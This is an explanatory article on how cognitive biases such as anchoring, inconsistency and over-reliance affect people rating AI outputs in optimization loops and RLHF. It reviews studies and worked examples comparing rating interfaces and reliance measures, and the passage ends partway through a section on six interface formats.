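# Designing user interfaces that reduce cognitive bias when people rate AI outputs

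## How people rate machine outputs in a loop, and where bias enters

A rating loop is a system that shows a person outputs, collects their ratings or choices, and uses them to produce the next outputs. Many AI tools improve their outputs this way. For example, a photo program shows four versions of a picture and the user scores each one, or a chatbot company pays people to compare pairs of answers. Researchers also call this human-in-the-loop optimization. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025) lists exoskeletons, wearable devices, haptic displays and design tools among the method's uses.

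The method is only as reliable as the ratings, and people make consistent errors when they rate. *Beyond Isolation* (von Felten, 2025) defines a cognitive bias as a systematic deviation from rational decision-making. Such biases often come from mental shortcuts that save effort. Interface designers can't remove these shortcuts, but they do decide what raters see, in what order, and what question raters answer.

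In each round, the system picks some settings, such as a photo's brightness and contrast, and generates one or more outputs from them. The person rates the outputs. The system then updates a statistical model of how ratings depend on settings and uses it to pick settings for the next round. The loop ends when the person is satisfied or gives up.

A rating error carries into later rounds. If someone gives a good output a low score, the model produces fewer outputs like it, the next round looks worse than it should, and the person judges that round against a memory of better ones. Bias can also start with the machine. Von Felten cites an experiment by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot in which a generative AI system over-represented white men as financial managers, and its users then made more biased judgments than before.

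Chatbot training is a slower loop of the same kind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers tune the chatbot to score well on that second model. A rater's mistakes reach everyone who uses the chatbot, but the rater may never see the effects because the next outputs may go to other people.

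### How Bayesian optimization chooses the next output

Many rating loops use Bayesian optimization, a method that estimates from the ratings so far how good untried settings are, then picks which to try next. Its advantage is that it needs few ratings. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010) counts human judgments among the most demanding measurements to collect, because every question takes up a person's time and patience.

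The method combines a model with a rule for choosing which setting to try next. The model, usually a Gaussian process, predicts a rating for every untried setting and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It assumes that similar settings get similar ratings, so its predictions are more certain near settings the person has already rated and less certain further away. The rule favours settings with high predicted ratings (exploitation) and settings whose predicted ratings are uncertain (exploration).

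Suppose a photo program has one setting, brightness, which runs from 0 to 10, and the user rates pictures from 1 to 5. So far the user has given brightness 2 a rating of 2 and brightness 6 a rating of 4. The program predicts ratings with a Gaussian process, which starts by predicting a rating of 3 at every setting, with a standard deviation of 1. It assumes that the ratings at two settings x and x′ have a correlation of exp(−(x − x′)²/8), which is 0.61 for settings two steps apart and 0.14 for settings four steps apart. The program then chooses the setting where the predicted rating plus its standard deviation is highest.

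| Brightness | Predicted rating | Standard deviation | Sum | Sum if brightness 6 had received a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

The program tries brightness 8 next because it is close enough to the picture the user liked to look promising, and far enough away to give the model new information. The last column shows the effect of changing a single rating. If the user had been in a harsher mood and given brightness 6 a 2, the program would have jumped to brightness 10, the far end of the range, and shown the user a glaring picture in the next round.

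This simple model treats each rating as exact. Real systems usually allow for some noise, so they react less sharply to each rating. But Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* that an optimizer with noisy input needs many more rounds to settle, which is a burden when a person has to sit through them.

A common variant, preferential Bayesian optimization, keeps only the comparisons. Ratings of 3, 4, 5 and 1 for four outputs become six statements that one output is worse than another. The model infers a hidden quality score f for each output from these statements. In Brochu and colleagues' version, the probability that a person prefers A to B is Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2·σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ is the typical size of a random error. The probability is one half if A and B are equally good,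 and it climbs towards 1 as A's quality rises relative to B's. The formula allows for random mistakes, which are as likely to favour A as B, but not for a bias that pushes every judgment the same way.

Both versions assume that a person's preferences are stable and complete. Stable means that one fixed function f describes what the person wants from the first round to the last. Complete means that the person has a preference to report among whatever outputs the system shows. That preference can be indifference, the judgment that two outputs are equally good, but a person who doesn't know which output is better does not have complete preferences.

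Engineers can relax the first assumption. *Time-Aware Latent Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026) presents an optimizer for goals that change over time. In one test, the importance of several properties of a molecule drifts from round to round. This drift was simulated and smooth, and the preferences of a person who changes their mind halfway through a task may shift less smoothly.

### Anchoring, inconsistency and over-reliance

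Anchoring is the tendency of a judgment to shift toward an earlier number, output or suggestion. A shopper who has just looked at a $900 coat finds a $400 one reasonable. Even an irrelevant number can have this effect. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimate what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

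When people rate outputs in a loop, they mostly anchor on earlier outputs. Brochu and colleagues warned in 2010 that when people score animations on a numerical scale, their early experiences dominate the scale and their use of it drifts over time.

A rater is inconsistent when they give different ratings to the same or an equivalent output, or when their preferences contradict each other. For example, a teacher is inconsistent if they give an essay a B on Monday and the same essay a C on Friday. So is someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

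People who rate AI text often contradict their own earlier choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants compare the same pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart. They favoured the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in 58.6% (17 of 29) of those where their first preference was slight. The sample is small, but it suggests that slight preferences carry very little information.

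Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same inconsistency in two existing datasets of human ratings. One annotator had scored the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot offers help, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. In a dataset of harm ratings, people gave scores more than 15 points apart to 29% of prompt pairs with the same meaning but different wording. The paper also reports a figure of 36% for similar pairs in that dataset, but this is less useful because it includes pairs in which one prompt really was more harmful than the other.

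Their explanation is that people often have no settled opinion to report and form one on the spot. People may have no opinion at all about the greeting. If so, the assumption that preferences are complete fails, as does the assumption that they are stable.

An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) fits this account. Fifty people chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly replaced the chosen answer with the rejected one, and participants did not notice in 91% of those trials. Some gave reasons that fit only the swapped answer. Participants could not compare the two answers on that page, so poor memory for unfamiliar text may explain part of the effect. Neither this experiment nor the dataset analysis involved a fast loop, in which a person's ratings change what that person sees a minute later.

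Over-reliance means accepting a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. A suggestion is a label, score or answer that the machine proposes and the person can accept or change. A driver who follows the navigation system down a closed road over-relies on it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking whether it matches the patient's symptoms.

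The opposite fault is under-reliance, which means rejecting a suggestion that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the goal as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. An evaluator can measure over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accept, and under-reliance as the share of right ones they reject. Neither rate measures perceived trust, which is how much people say they trust a system. People can praise a tool but ignore its suggestions, or click "accept" on a tool they distrust because they are tired. Much of the research on over-reliance concerns single decisions with AI advice, so it applies only indirectly to repeated rating.

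### A rating loop that failed

*The Human in the Infinite Loop* (Ou, Buschek and colleagues, 2022) offers design guidelines for rating loops, drawn from a disappointing attempt to build a tool for 3D artists with an industrial partner. The surface of a 3D model consists of small flat polygons, sometimes millions of them, and artists remove as many as they can without spoiling the shape so that a computer can draw the model faster. The algorithm that removes the polygons has nine parameters, and the tool was meant to spare artists the months or years they can take to learn to work with a new algorithm of this sort.

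The artist uploaded a model, and the server computed four simplified variants in seconds to minutes. The artist rated each one from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), or 0 to skip a variant with faulty geometry. Preferential Bayesian optimization turned the ratings into comparisons and chose the settings for four new variants.

Two professional artists used the tool almost daily for three months and produced 549 sequences of ratings. Of these, 415 ended in the first round, before any optimization. Only 16 of the other 134 (11.9%) ended with a satisfactory model. The paper does not record how many of the 415 ended because the artist already liked a variant, so the tool's overall success rate could be anywhere from 3% (if none did) to 79% (if all did). The 11.9% covers the cases in which the first four variants were not good enough, which were presumably harder.

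The researchers then ran a lab study with 20 people. Four had more than a year of industrial experience in 3D modelling, and the rest had none. Each person worked on five simple models (a monkey, a teapot, a rose, a cow and a pumpkin), once with the polygon edges visible and once without, for a total of 200 sequences. Participants could stop when satisfied, and the researchers ended any sequence that reached round 11. Participants reached a satisfactory result in 97 sequences (48.5%).

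Average ratings should rise if a loop is working, so Ou and colleagues looked for trends in the 79 lab sequences that lasted at least four rounds. An augmented Dickey–Fuller test classed 36 of them as stationary, meaning that the ratings fluctuated around a constant level. The researchers ran a Mann–Kendall test, which checks whether later values tend to exceed earlier ones, on the other 43 and found a rising average rating in four. The optimizer's estimate of the best degree of simplification rose in three sequences and fell in six.

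The lack of progress is striking, but the tests had little power to detect any. Four averages fall in perfect ascending or descending order by chance one time in twelve, so a four-round sequence cannot reach the usual 5% significance level in a two-sided Mann–Kendall test, even if every round improves on the last. The selection also makes the tool look worse, because the analysis excluded sequences that produced a good model in the first three rounds.

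If only 79 sequences reached a fourth round, then 121 ended within three rounds, which is 24 more than the total number of successes. So in at least 24 sequences, the participant stopped unsatisfied when the optimizer had barely started.

The researchers interviewed the two artists about odd ratings. In one round, an artist had rated four variants of a head 5, 3, 4 and 1, although the last two were identical. He said that his ratings depended strongly on what he had seen before and that he tended to give one model per round a terrible score. He had also sometimes stopped giving high scores because he had settled on a different objective.

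In another case, an artist rated a cylinder lower than a near-identical one with more polygons because he thought the latter handled the inner edges better. In a third, all four variants of a wheel received a 5, although one had a defect at the back. The tool had displayed the wheel from the front.

### Bias, the optimizer or the task

Ou and colleagues explain the failures mainly by three psychological effects on judgment. The first is anchoring. The artists compared each variant with everything they had seen before, so the same model could earn different scores at different times. The second is loss aversion, the tendency to hold on to what one has instead of risking it for something better. Once artists had seen a fairly good model, they may have clung to it and marked down new proposals. The third is diminishing returns. After several good models, further improvements impress people less,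 but an occasional poor model still annoys them. One artist said that after a partially good result "it gets frustrating to see the more flawed output". The researchers proposed remedies, such as a timeline of saved results, but did not test them.

These explanations are plausible, but the researchers matched theories to the failures after seeing them, and some theories fit better than others. Anchoring on earlier rounds cannot by itself explain the scores for the two identical heads, because both appeared in the same round. The artist's habit of giving one terrible score per round explains them better, and position might too. Wu recalls an older experiment with four identical pairs of stockings, in which people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one and never mentioned position as a reason.

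The evidence for loss aversion is even weaker. *The Intelligence in the Loop* (Ou, 2023), a doctoral thesis that retells the study with numbered cases, links the wheel case to both loss aversion and diminishing returns. But the artist in that case overlooked a defect he couldn't see from the front, rather than turning down a better wheel. Accepting a faulty output also looks a little like over-reliance, but the tool never proposed a rating, so the study can't measure over-reliance in the strict sense.

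Ou and colleagues acknowledge that their data show correlation, not causation. They still think that human error probably came first, because the optimizer started every sequence with the same internal settings. This does not follow, since those settings could have been bad for every sequence.

There is some reason to suspect the optimizer's model and the length of its search. The model was isotropic, meaning that it treated a change in any of the nine parameters as equally important, and the researchers fixed how far each rating should influence the estimates for similar variants. Brochu and colleagues call the choice of these assumptions crucial and describe the common practice of giving each parameter its own setting and learning those settings from data. An average lab sequence of five rounds showed about 20 variants, whereas testing every combination of just three values per parameter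 would take 19,683. Bayesian optimization is designed to avoid such exhaustive searches, but 20 samples is not many for nine parameters, even with a perfectly consistent rater.

The task could also be at fault. The paper cites a known result in geometry processing that no simplification can preserve every geometric property at once. For some of the partner's large and complicated models, there may have been no variant that a professional would accept. Raters' standards matter too. In a later experiment with 60 people on text, photos and 3D models, Ou found that participants with more expertise went through more rounds and were less satisfied, while novices stopped sooner with results of similar quality. A "satisfactory" rating therefore depends on the rater as well as the loop, so it is hard to conclude much from the gap between 11.9% in the field and 48.5% in the lab.

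The study also did not include a second interface. The researchers ran no A/B test in the field because they had only two users and did not want to confuse them by silently changing the tool's behavior. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether a different way of showing or rating the variants would have made any of the failed sequences succeed. A simulated rater with one fixed preference, similar to one Ou and colleagues suggest, would help separate the explanations. If the optimizer also failed to find a good model for that rater within ten rounds, human inconsistency would not be the main problem.

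## Define an error before choosing a design

Ou and colleagues counted a sequence as a success when the person rating it found the result satisfactory. Nobody could check that judgment against a correct answer, because there is no correct way for a simplified teapot to look. Testing whether a new interface reduces errors requires first defining an error, and the definition depends on the task.

### Right answers and matters of taste

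Some tasks have a right answer that doesn't depend on the rater, such as whether a photo contains a stop sign or whether a summary of a contract gives the correct signing date. For these tasks, an error is a final answer that differs from the right one. Someone still has to establish the right answer, which can take some ingenuity. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The researchers knew which reviews were fake because crowd workers had written them for the dataset.

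Other tasks are matters of taste, such as choosing the better of two accurate summaries or the best colours for a photo. A rating can't be wrong here merely because someone else disagrees with it. But raters can still go wrong by their own standards:

- They can miss something they care about, like the defect at the back of the wheel.
- They can rate inconsistently or anchor on a suggested score.
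- They can finish with an output that they like less than one they saw in round two.

A change of mind, like that of the artist who settled on a different objective, is not an error. The optimizer could not distinguish such a change from carelessness, but an evaluator should.

Over-reliance is hard to define for matters of taste because no suggestion is strictly wrong. An evaluator could compare the ratings a person gives with and without a suggestion. But if people form many of their opinions on the spot, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, the rating without a suggestion is an unreliable standard. It may be more useful to show people their final output next to a few earlier ones, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which they prefer.

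Many tasks involve both accuracy and style. A summary can read well and still give a wrong date, and a single score from 1 to 5 doesn't show which of these the rater noticed. It is better to count wrong dates separately from complaints about style.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice, notes that researchers have mostly studied reliance measures in classification tasks with a fixed answer. It describes measures for generative AI, whose outputs often have no fixed answer, as highly underexplored. The rates below therefore apply directly to labels, facts and defects, but only loosely to summaries and colours.

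### Why fewer wrong acceptances can mean lower accuracy

Final accuracy is the share of answers that are right after the person has accepted or changed the AI's suggestions. It depends on how often the AI is right, the over-reliance rate (how often people accept wrong suggestions) and the under-reliance rate (how often they reject right ones). Reliance is perfectly appropriate when both rates are zero.

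Suppose a company is choosing between two interfaces for checking AI-proposed labels. With interface A, users accept 95% of correct suggestions and 70% of wrong ones. With interface B, they accept 85% of correct suggestions and 40% of wrong ones. Each item has only two possible labels, so rejecting a wrong suggestion gives the correct label, and rejecting a correct one causes an error. The table shows the results for 100 suggestions.

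| AI accuracy | Interface | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | A | 76 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 82% |
| 80% | B | 68 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 80% |
| 60% | A | 57 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 69% |
| 60% | B | 51 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 75% |

B cuts the over-reliance rate from 70% to 40% but raises the under-reliance rate from 5% to 15%. When the AI is right 80% of the time, B's users make more mistakes overall, because they see many more right suggestions than wrong ones.

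Let p be the share of suggestions that are right. Final accuracy is 0.95p + 0.30(1 − p) with A and 0.85p + 0.60(1 − p) with B. These are equal when 0.10p = 0.30(1 − p), or p = 0.75. B is more accurate below 75%, and A is more accurate above it. With B, people catch three more of every ten wrong suggestions than with A but lose one more of every ten right ones, so B is less accurate once right suggestions outnumber wrong ones by more than three to one.

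The company should also compare both interfaces with having no human checker. Accepting every suggestion from the AI, which is 80% accurate, gives the same accuracy as interface B. Users of interface A are more accurate than the AI alone as long as the AI's accuracy is below about 86%.

Three things could change the choice:

- Mistakes may differ in cost. At 80% AI accuracy, B's users accept six fewer wrong suggestions per hundred than A's and reject eight more right ones. B is still the better choice if a wrong acceptance costs over a third more than a wrong rejection, as it well might if the labels concern tumours.
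- There may be more than two labels. If users who reject a wrong suggestion find the right label only half the time, the break-even point falls from 75% to 60%.
- People may not keep the same habits when the AI gets better or worse, so the company should measure both rates again after a major update.

Real experiments show a similar trade-off. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that longer decision times were associated with keeping more right answers despite wrong advice, but also with ignoring more right advice. This correlation doesn't prove that slowing people down would cause both effects.

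Decision accuracy alone can also mislead. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that is right 70% of the time and people who can't tell its right suggestions from its wrong ones. They accept half of all suggestions and reach 50% accuracy. Two kinds of explanation each raise their accuracy to 60%. With the first, people accept 30% of suggestions, all of them right, while with the second they accept 90%, including every wrong one. If the AI's accuracy then fell to 50%, and people still accepted the same share of right suggestions and the same share of wrong ones, the first group would be right 71% of the time and the second 43%.

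In a rating loop, the ratings themselves can also change p. At 80% AI accuracy, A's users give 18 wrong labels per hundred and B's users give 20. But 14 of A's wrong labels repeat the AI's own mistakes, compared with 8 of B's. Training on A's labels might therefore entrench those mistakes, but the studies here mostly concern separate decisions and don't test this.

### Three figures for the same over-reliance

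Published over-reliance rates are hard to compare because researchers divide by different things. Schemmer and colleagues object to the simple rate used above because it counts cases in which the person would have made the same mistake alone. They have people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer. They count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice disagree, and calculate two measures:

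- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which people switch to the AI's answer, out of those in which they were wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which people keep their answer, out of those in which they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

Both are 1 when reliance is perfect. Studies such as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) have since adopted them.

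Suppose users of interface A, where the AI is right 80% of the time, answer before they see each suggestion. On the 20 items where the AI is wrong, they start with the right answer 12 times and the AI's wrong answer 8 times. They keep all 8 wrong answers and switch to the AI's answer in 6 of the other 12 cases. The simple over-reliance rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%. By Schemmer and colleagues' method, it is 6 out of 12, or 50%.

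The appendix of *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* gives a formula that produces a third figure. It divides those 6 cases by all initial disagreements, including those in which the AI was right. If users also started with the wrong answer on 20 of the 80 items the AI got right, there were 32 disagreements, and the over-reliance rate is 19%. The formula doesn't match the review's text, which defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice.

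The simple rate is more useful for collecting training labels, since a wrong label does the same damage whether or not the AI caused it. RSR is better for testing whether the AI's advice leads people to abandon right answers. But it requires people to answer once before they see the advice, and they may then cling to that first answer. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have lowered RAIR in their experiment. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to study people who see the task and the advice together, partly because many real decisions include no separate first answer.

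The meaning of "appropriate reliance" varies too. Schemmer and colleagues use the term only when the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. Interface A in the example meets this standard because its users are right 72% of the time at first and 82% at the end, while the AI is right 80% of the time. Yet these users accept 70% of the wrong suggestions. Schoeffer and colleagues speak of over-reliance when people accept more suggestions than the AI gets right. By that measure, A's users over-rely because they accept 90 of 100 suggestions when only 80 are right, and B's users under-rely because they accept 76, even though these include 8 of the 20 wrong ones.

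### Trust and behaviour

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so they need not match. In Schemmer and colleagues' example, a client distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Time pressure and self-confidence also affect reliance, so Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

The hotel review experiment shows that the two can differ. Schemmer and colleagues analysed the answers of 199 people, who each judged 16 reviews, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their answer. Half of them also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. Afterwards, everyone rated their trust in the AI on a seven-point scale, using four statements such as "I think I can trust the AI."

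| Measure | Verdict only | Verdict and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People who saw the highlights accepted more of the correct advice that contradicted them, but their trust was practically the same. The highlights would have seemed to do nothing if the study had measured only trust. The benefit is fairly uncertain, though. The difference in RAIR was barely statistically significant (p = 0.05), and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Both groups also did little better than chance, so the result may not apply to tasks that people are good at.

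Participants who trusted the AI more followed more of its good advice (higher RAIR) and more of its bad advice (lower RSR). Both links were weak, and because participants rated their trust at the end, following the AI may have raised their trust rather than the reverse. If trust does affect reliance this way, raising it is a bit like moving from interface B to interface A, which helps when the AI is usually right and hurts when it is often wrong.

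Papers sometimes use "trust" for behaviour and "reliance" for an attitude, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Schemmer and colleagues cite two earlier papers that define "appropriate trust" as following right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, which is behaviour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a dashboard with a chatbot for industrial decisions, measures "intended reliance" by how willing participants say they are to rely on the system in future, which is an attitude. The paper states this openly, but a reader who sees only "reliance" could easily take it for behaviour.

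*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found similar confusion over which measures show appropriate reliance. Eight of its 22 studies reported how often people agreed with the AI, but agreement doesn't show whether the AI was right. Thirteen reported over-reliance, and according to the review's list, four of those reported neither under-reliance nor RAIR. In those four, the over-reliance figure alone can't show whether people became more discerning or rejected more of the AI's outputs, right or wrong.

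The review covers only studies with at least one objective measure of appropriate reliance, excluding those that measured just trust or agreement, so the confusion is probably worse in the rest of the literature. Its studies also don't closely resemble repeated rating. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people or crowd workers, and according to the review, few studies track how reliance changes over time.

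### Better results with less control

Designers' feelings and results can also diverge when an optimizer leads the design process. Chan, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Designing Interaction Techniques*, asked 40 novice designers to improve a way of touching distant objects in virtual reality. The user's virtual hand moves further than the real one once the arm stretches past a certain point, and the controller vibrates near the target. The designers had to set four parameters: where the extra reach and the vibration each begin, and how strong each is.

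Twenty designers had up to an hour to adjust the parameters with sliders, and could run a formal test of 36 target touches whenever they liked. For each of the other 20, a Bayesian optimizer proposed 40 designs one at a time, and the designer ran the formal test on each. These designers then picked three favourites from the designs that no other design beat on both speed and accuracy. The optimizer learned from measured times and errors instead of ratings, so inconsistent opinions could not skew its proposals.

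In a final test, the designs from the optimizer group had an average spatial error (how far the virtual hand overshot the target) of 1.5 cm, compared with 2.2 cm for the slider group. Speed did not differ significantly. The optimizer group reported less mental demand and effort, but also felt less control over the design and less ownership of the result. One participant said it "felt like working for the AI on those trials". The groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the final designs or their confidence in them.

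So the preferred interface depends on the measure. The optimizer does better on spatial error, the sliders do better on sense of control, and neither does better on satisfaction. Some designers thought the optimizer was broken when it proposed a design worse than the last one. A Bayesian optimizer can do this when it explores uncertain settings, so people can lose trust in a system that is working as intended.

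Some of the accuracy gain may have come from practice rather than the optimizer. The optimizer group spent an average of 78 minutes on the task and touched 1,440 targets in formal tests, while the slider group spent 52 minutes and touched about 450. The slider group also practised informally, but the designers tested their own final designs, so a difference in practice could have affected their accuracy. Having other people test both sets of designs would settle this.

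### Questions to ask when an interface "improves trust"

- Did the researchers record what people said or what they did? If they used a questionnaire, did it ask about trust, satisfaction or control?
- What counted as an error, and who decided? For a matter of taste, did people still prefer their final choice when they saw it next to the alternatives?
- How many wrong suggestions did people accept, and how many right ones did they reject? What did the researchers divide each number by, and were there enough wrong suggestions for a reliable estimate?
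- How often was the AI right in the study, and how often is it right in practice? Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, but they chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them.
- Did people using the interface do better than the AI alone, and better than people without the AI?
- Did both groups have the same amount of time and practice?
- Did people make separate decisions, or did their answers affect what they saw next?

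## Choose how many outputs to show and what to ask

An interface can show one output at a time (pointwise), two (pairwise) or more than two (listwise). It can ask raters for scores, an order or both (hybrid). The table lists the six formats that Ou and colleagues compared in their 2026 paper on rating interfaces. Its entries are based on listwise formats that show four outputs and scales that have five steps.

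| Format | What the person does | Possible answers | What the system learns | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single slider | Scores one output | 5 | One score | The scale drifts |
| Pair | Picks the better of two, or a tie | 3 | Which is better, but not by how much | Circular preferences |
| Several sliders | Scores each of four outputs | 625 | Four scores | The scale drifts, and each round takes more work |
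| Strict ranking | Orders four outputs without ties | 24 | Six comparisons | People invent differences |
| Ranking with ties | Orders four outputs, ties allowed | 75 | Six comparisons, some of them ties | Nothing links one round to the next |
| Labelled ranking (hybrid) | Places four outputs on steps from "terrible" to "excellent" | 625 | Six comparisons and rough distances | The labels drift, and each round takes more work |

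The number of possible answers limits how much information the system can get from one answer. The amount it actually gets depends on whether the person would give the same answer again.

### What the system learns from each format

A single slider produces a score that an optimizer can use directly, but the same score can come to mean different things. Suppose the first few photos are dull and the user gives a decent one a 5, the top score. A better photo later can't score any higher, so the optimizer has no data showing that it is better. A finer scale leaves more room but takes longer to use. In 2010, Sparling and Sen timed 348 people for *Rating*, who took an average of 8.5 seconds per item with a "like" button, 10 seconds with five stars and 11 seconds with a 100-point slider.

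Asking users to choose between two outputs removes the need for a rating scale, but their preferences can be circular. A user might prefer photo A to B for its colours, B to C for its sharpness and C to A for its lighting. No set of quality scores fits all three answers, so the optimizer has to treat at least one as a mistake. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a method for cleaning preference data, lists near ties and questions with several defensible answers among the common causes of circular preferences.

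Pooled data can show circular preferences even when each person is consistent. If three people rank photos A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' rankings of AI-generated graphics, treats an unusually high number of such cycles as a sign of groups of designers with different tastes.

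A listwise format collects several comparisons at once. Ratings of 3, 4, 5 and 1 for photos A, B, C and D, for example, give six pairwise relations:

- C is better than B, A and D.
- B is better than A and D.
- A is better than D.

Ranking n outputs without ties gives n(n − 1)/2 pairwise relations. Getting the same order of four photos by comparing two at a time would take at least three questions and sometimes five.

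However, these six relations provide less information than six separate answers. If the user overlooks a defect in D and gives it a 5, all three relations that involve D are wrong. Six separate questions would have given the user three chances to notice the defect. A list also can't express a circular preference, so the answers look consistent even if the person's preferences aren't.

*Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Mikkola, Todorović and colleagues, 2020) extends the listwise idea from a set of separate outputs to a continuous range. The user drags a control through the range and stops at the best output, which counts as a preference for it over every other point in the range. But the paper cites earlier work by Yuki Koyama and colleagues, who derived only two comparisons from each slider answer because adding more did not noticeably improve the optimization.

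Rankings are also hard to compare across rounds. The best photo in each round gets first place whether the round is good or poor, so the optimizer can't determine which of two winners is better unless some output appears in both rounds. A labelled ranking also links rounds, but only if the user's standard for "excellent" stays the same, which is the same problem that single sliders have.

The outputs in a list should also differ enough for people to tell them apart. In Savage and del Rio Chanona's *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024), the algorithm looks for options that are both promising and distinct, and an expert picks one to try. The researchers tested it with simulated experts, so we don't know how much easier real people would find the choice.

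Some interfaces ask how much better one output is than another. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from Cohere, describes a hybrid in which annotators score each of two answers from 1 to 5, then say whether one is much better or slightly better, or the two are tied. The extra detail did not change how the models ranked, but it made annotators more confident in their ratings. In the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people favoured the same answer again in 34 of 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it "much" better, compared with 59% for "slightly" better. The sample is so small that this gap could easily be chance.

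### Do people judge more consistently when they compare?

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings. Each expert scored 50 of the paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities and compared 612 pairs of those 50 on the same qualities. Agreement between experts was higher for comparisons (Kendall's W of 0.80) than for scores (0.70), on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

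Each expert made 3,060 comparisons but gave only 250 scores. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when they used equal numbers of each, so the larger amount of data doesn't fully explain the gap. They recommend using comparisons to establish the order, and the scores that experts agree on to fix the scale.

Agreement between people differs from consistency within one person, though. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring consistency. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations, viewing them either one at a time or two versions side by side. When two versions of a Chinese text contained the same error, translators marked the same words in both 27% of the time if they saw the versions separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. For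 English to German, the figures were 45% and 79%.

Some of this gain probably has another cause. The translators also became more consistent across versions they never saw side by side, from 27% to 47% for Chinese and from 46% to 64% for German. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing sharpened the translators' standards. But they collected the one-at-a-time data in 2023 and the rest in 2024, so another year of practice could also explain the increase.

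Comparisons are usually faster too, but people have to make more of them. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a comparison of paintings took 10.7 seconds and a rating took 27.3. With five judgments per painting in either format, comparisons save about 60% of the time. But the paper says ten comparisons per painting are needed for comparable performance, which reduces the saving to 21%. In a test with eight people, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that comparing image captions was faster than scoring them and led to more agreement.

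Scoring answers and choosing between them may measure different things. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected both scores and choices for AI answers and found that the preferences they implied disagreed 60% of the time. For example, people gave higher scores to answers packed with information but favoured accuracy when they compared two answers. Switching formats may therefore change what the system optimizes, as well as how noisy the ratings are.

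### Six interfaces in a rating loop

Unlike those studies, Ou and colleagues' 2022 experiment used ratings to produce the next outputs. They did not post the paper until October 2026.

The researchers recruited 635 people online and analysed data from 360 of them, 30 for each combination of format and task. They excluded, among others, people who spent less than three seconds per round on a summary or less than one second on a photo. Excluding these people could distort the comparison of speed if some formats encouraged rushing more than others.

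Half of the participants improved summaries of three news articles, and the other half the colours of three photos. The system adjusted four settings for the summaries, such as length, and five for the photos, such as brightness and contrast. It spread the settings widely in the first four rounds, and a Bayesian optimizer chose them from the fifth round on. Participants could then stop whenever they were satisfied, up to a limit of 20 rounds. Every format included an "I don't know" option.

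**Time and rounds.** Listwise formats took longer per round than formats with fewer outputs, but in the text task, people spent about as long on each output in a ranking with ties as in a pair. People with a single slider spent longer on each output than people with pairs. They also went through more rounds, partly because they saw fewer outputs in each one. After the opening rounds, they had seen four outputs, while people with pairs had seen up to eight.

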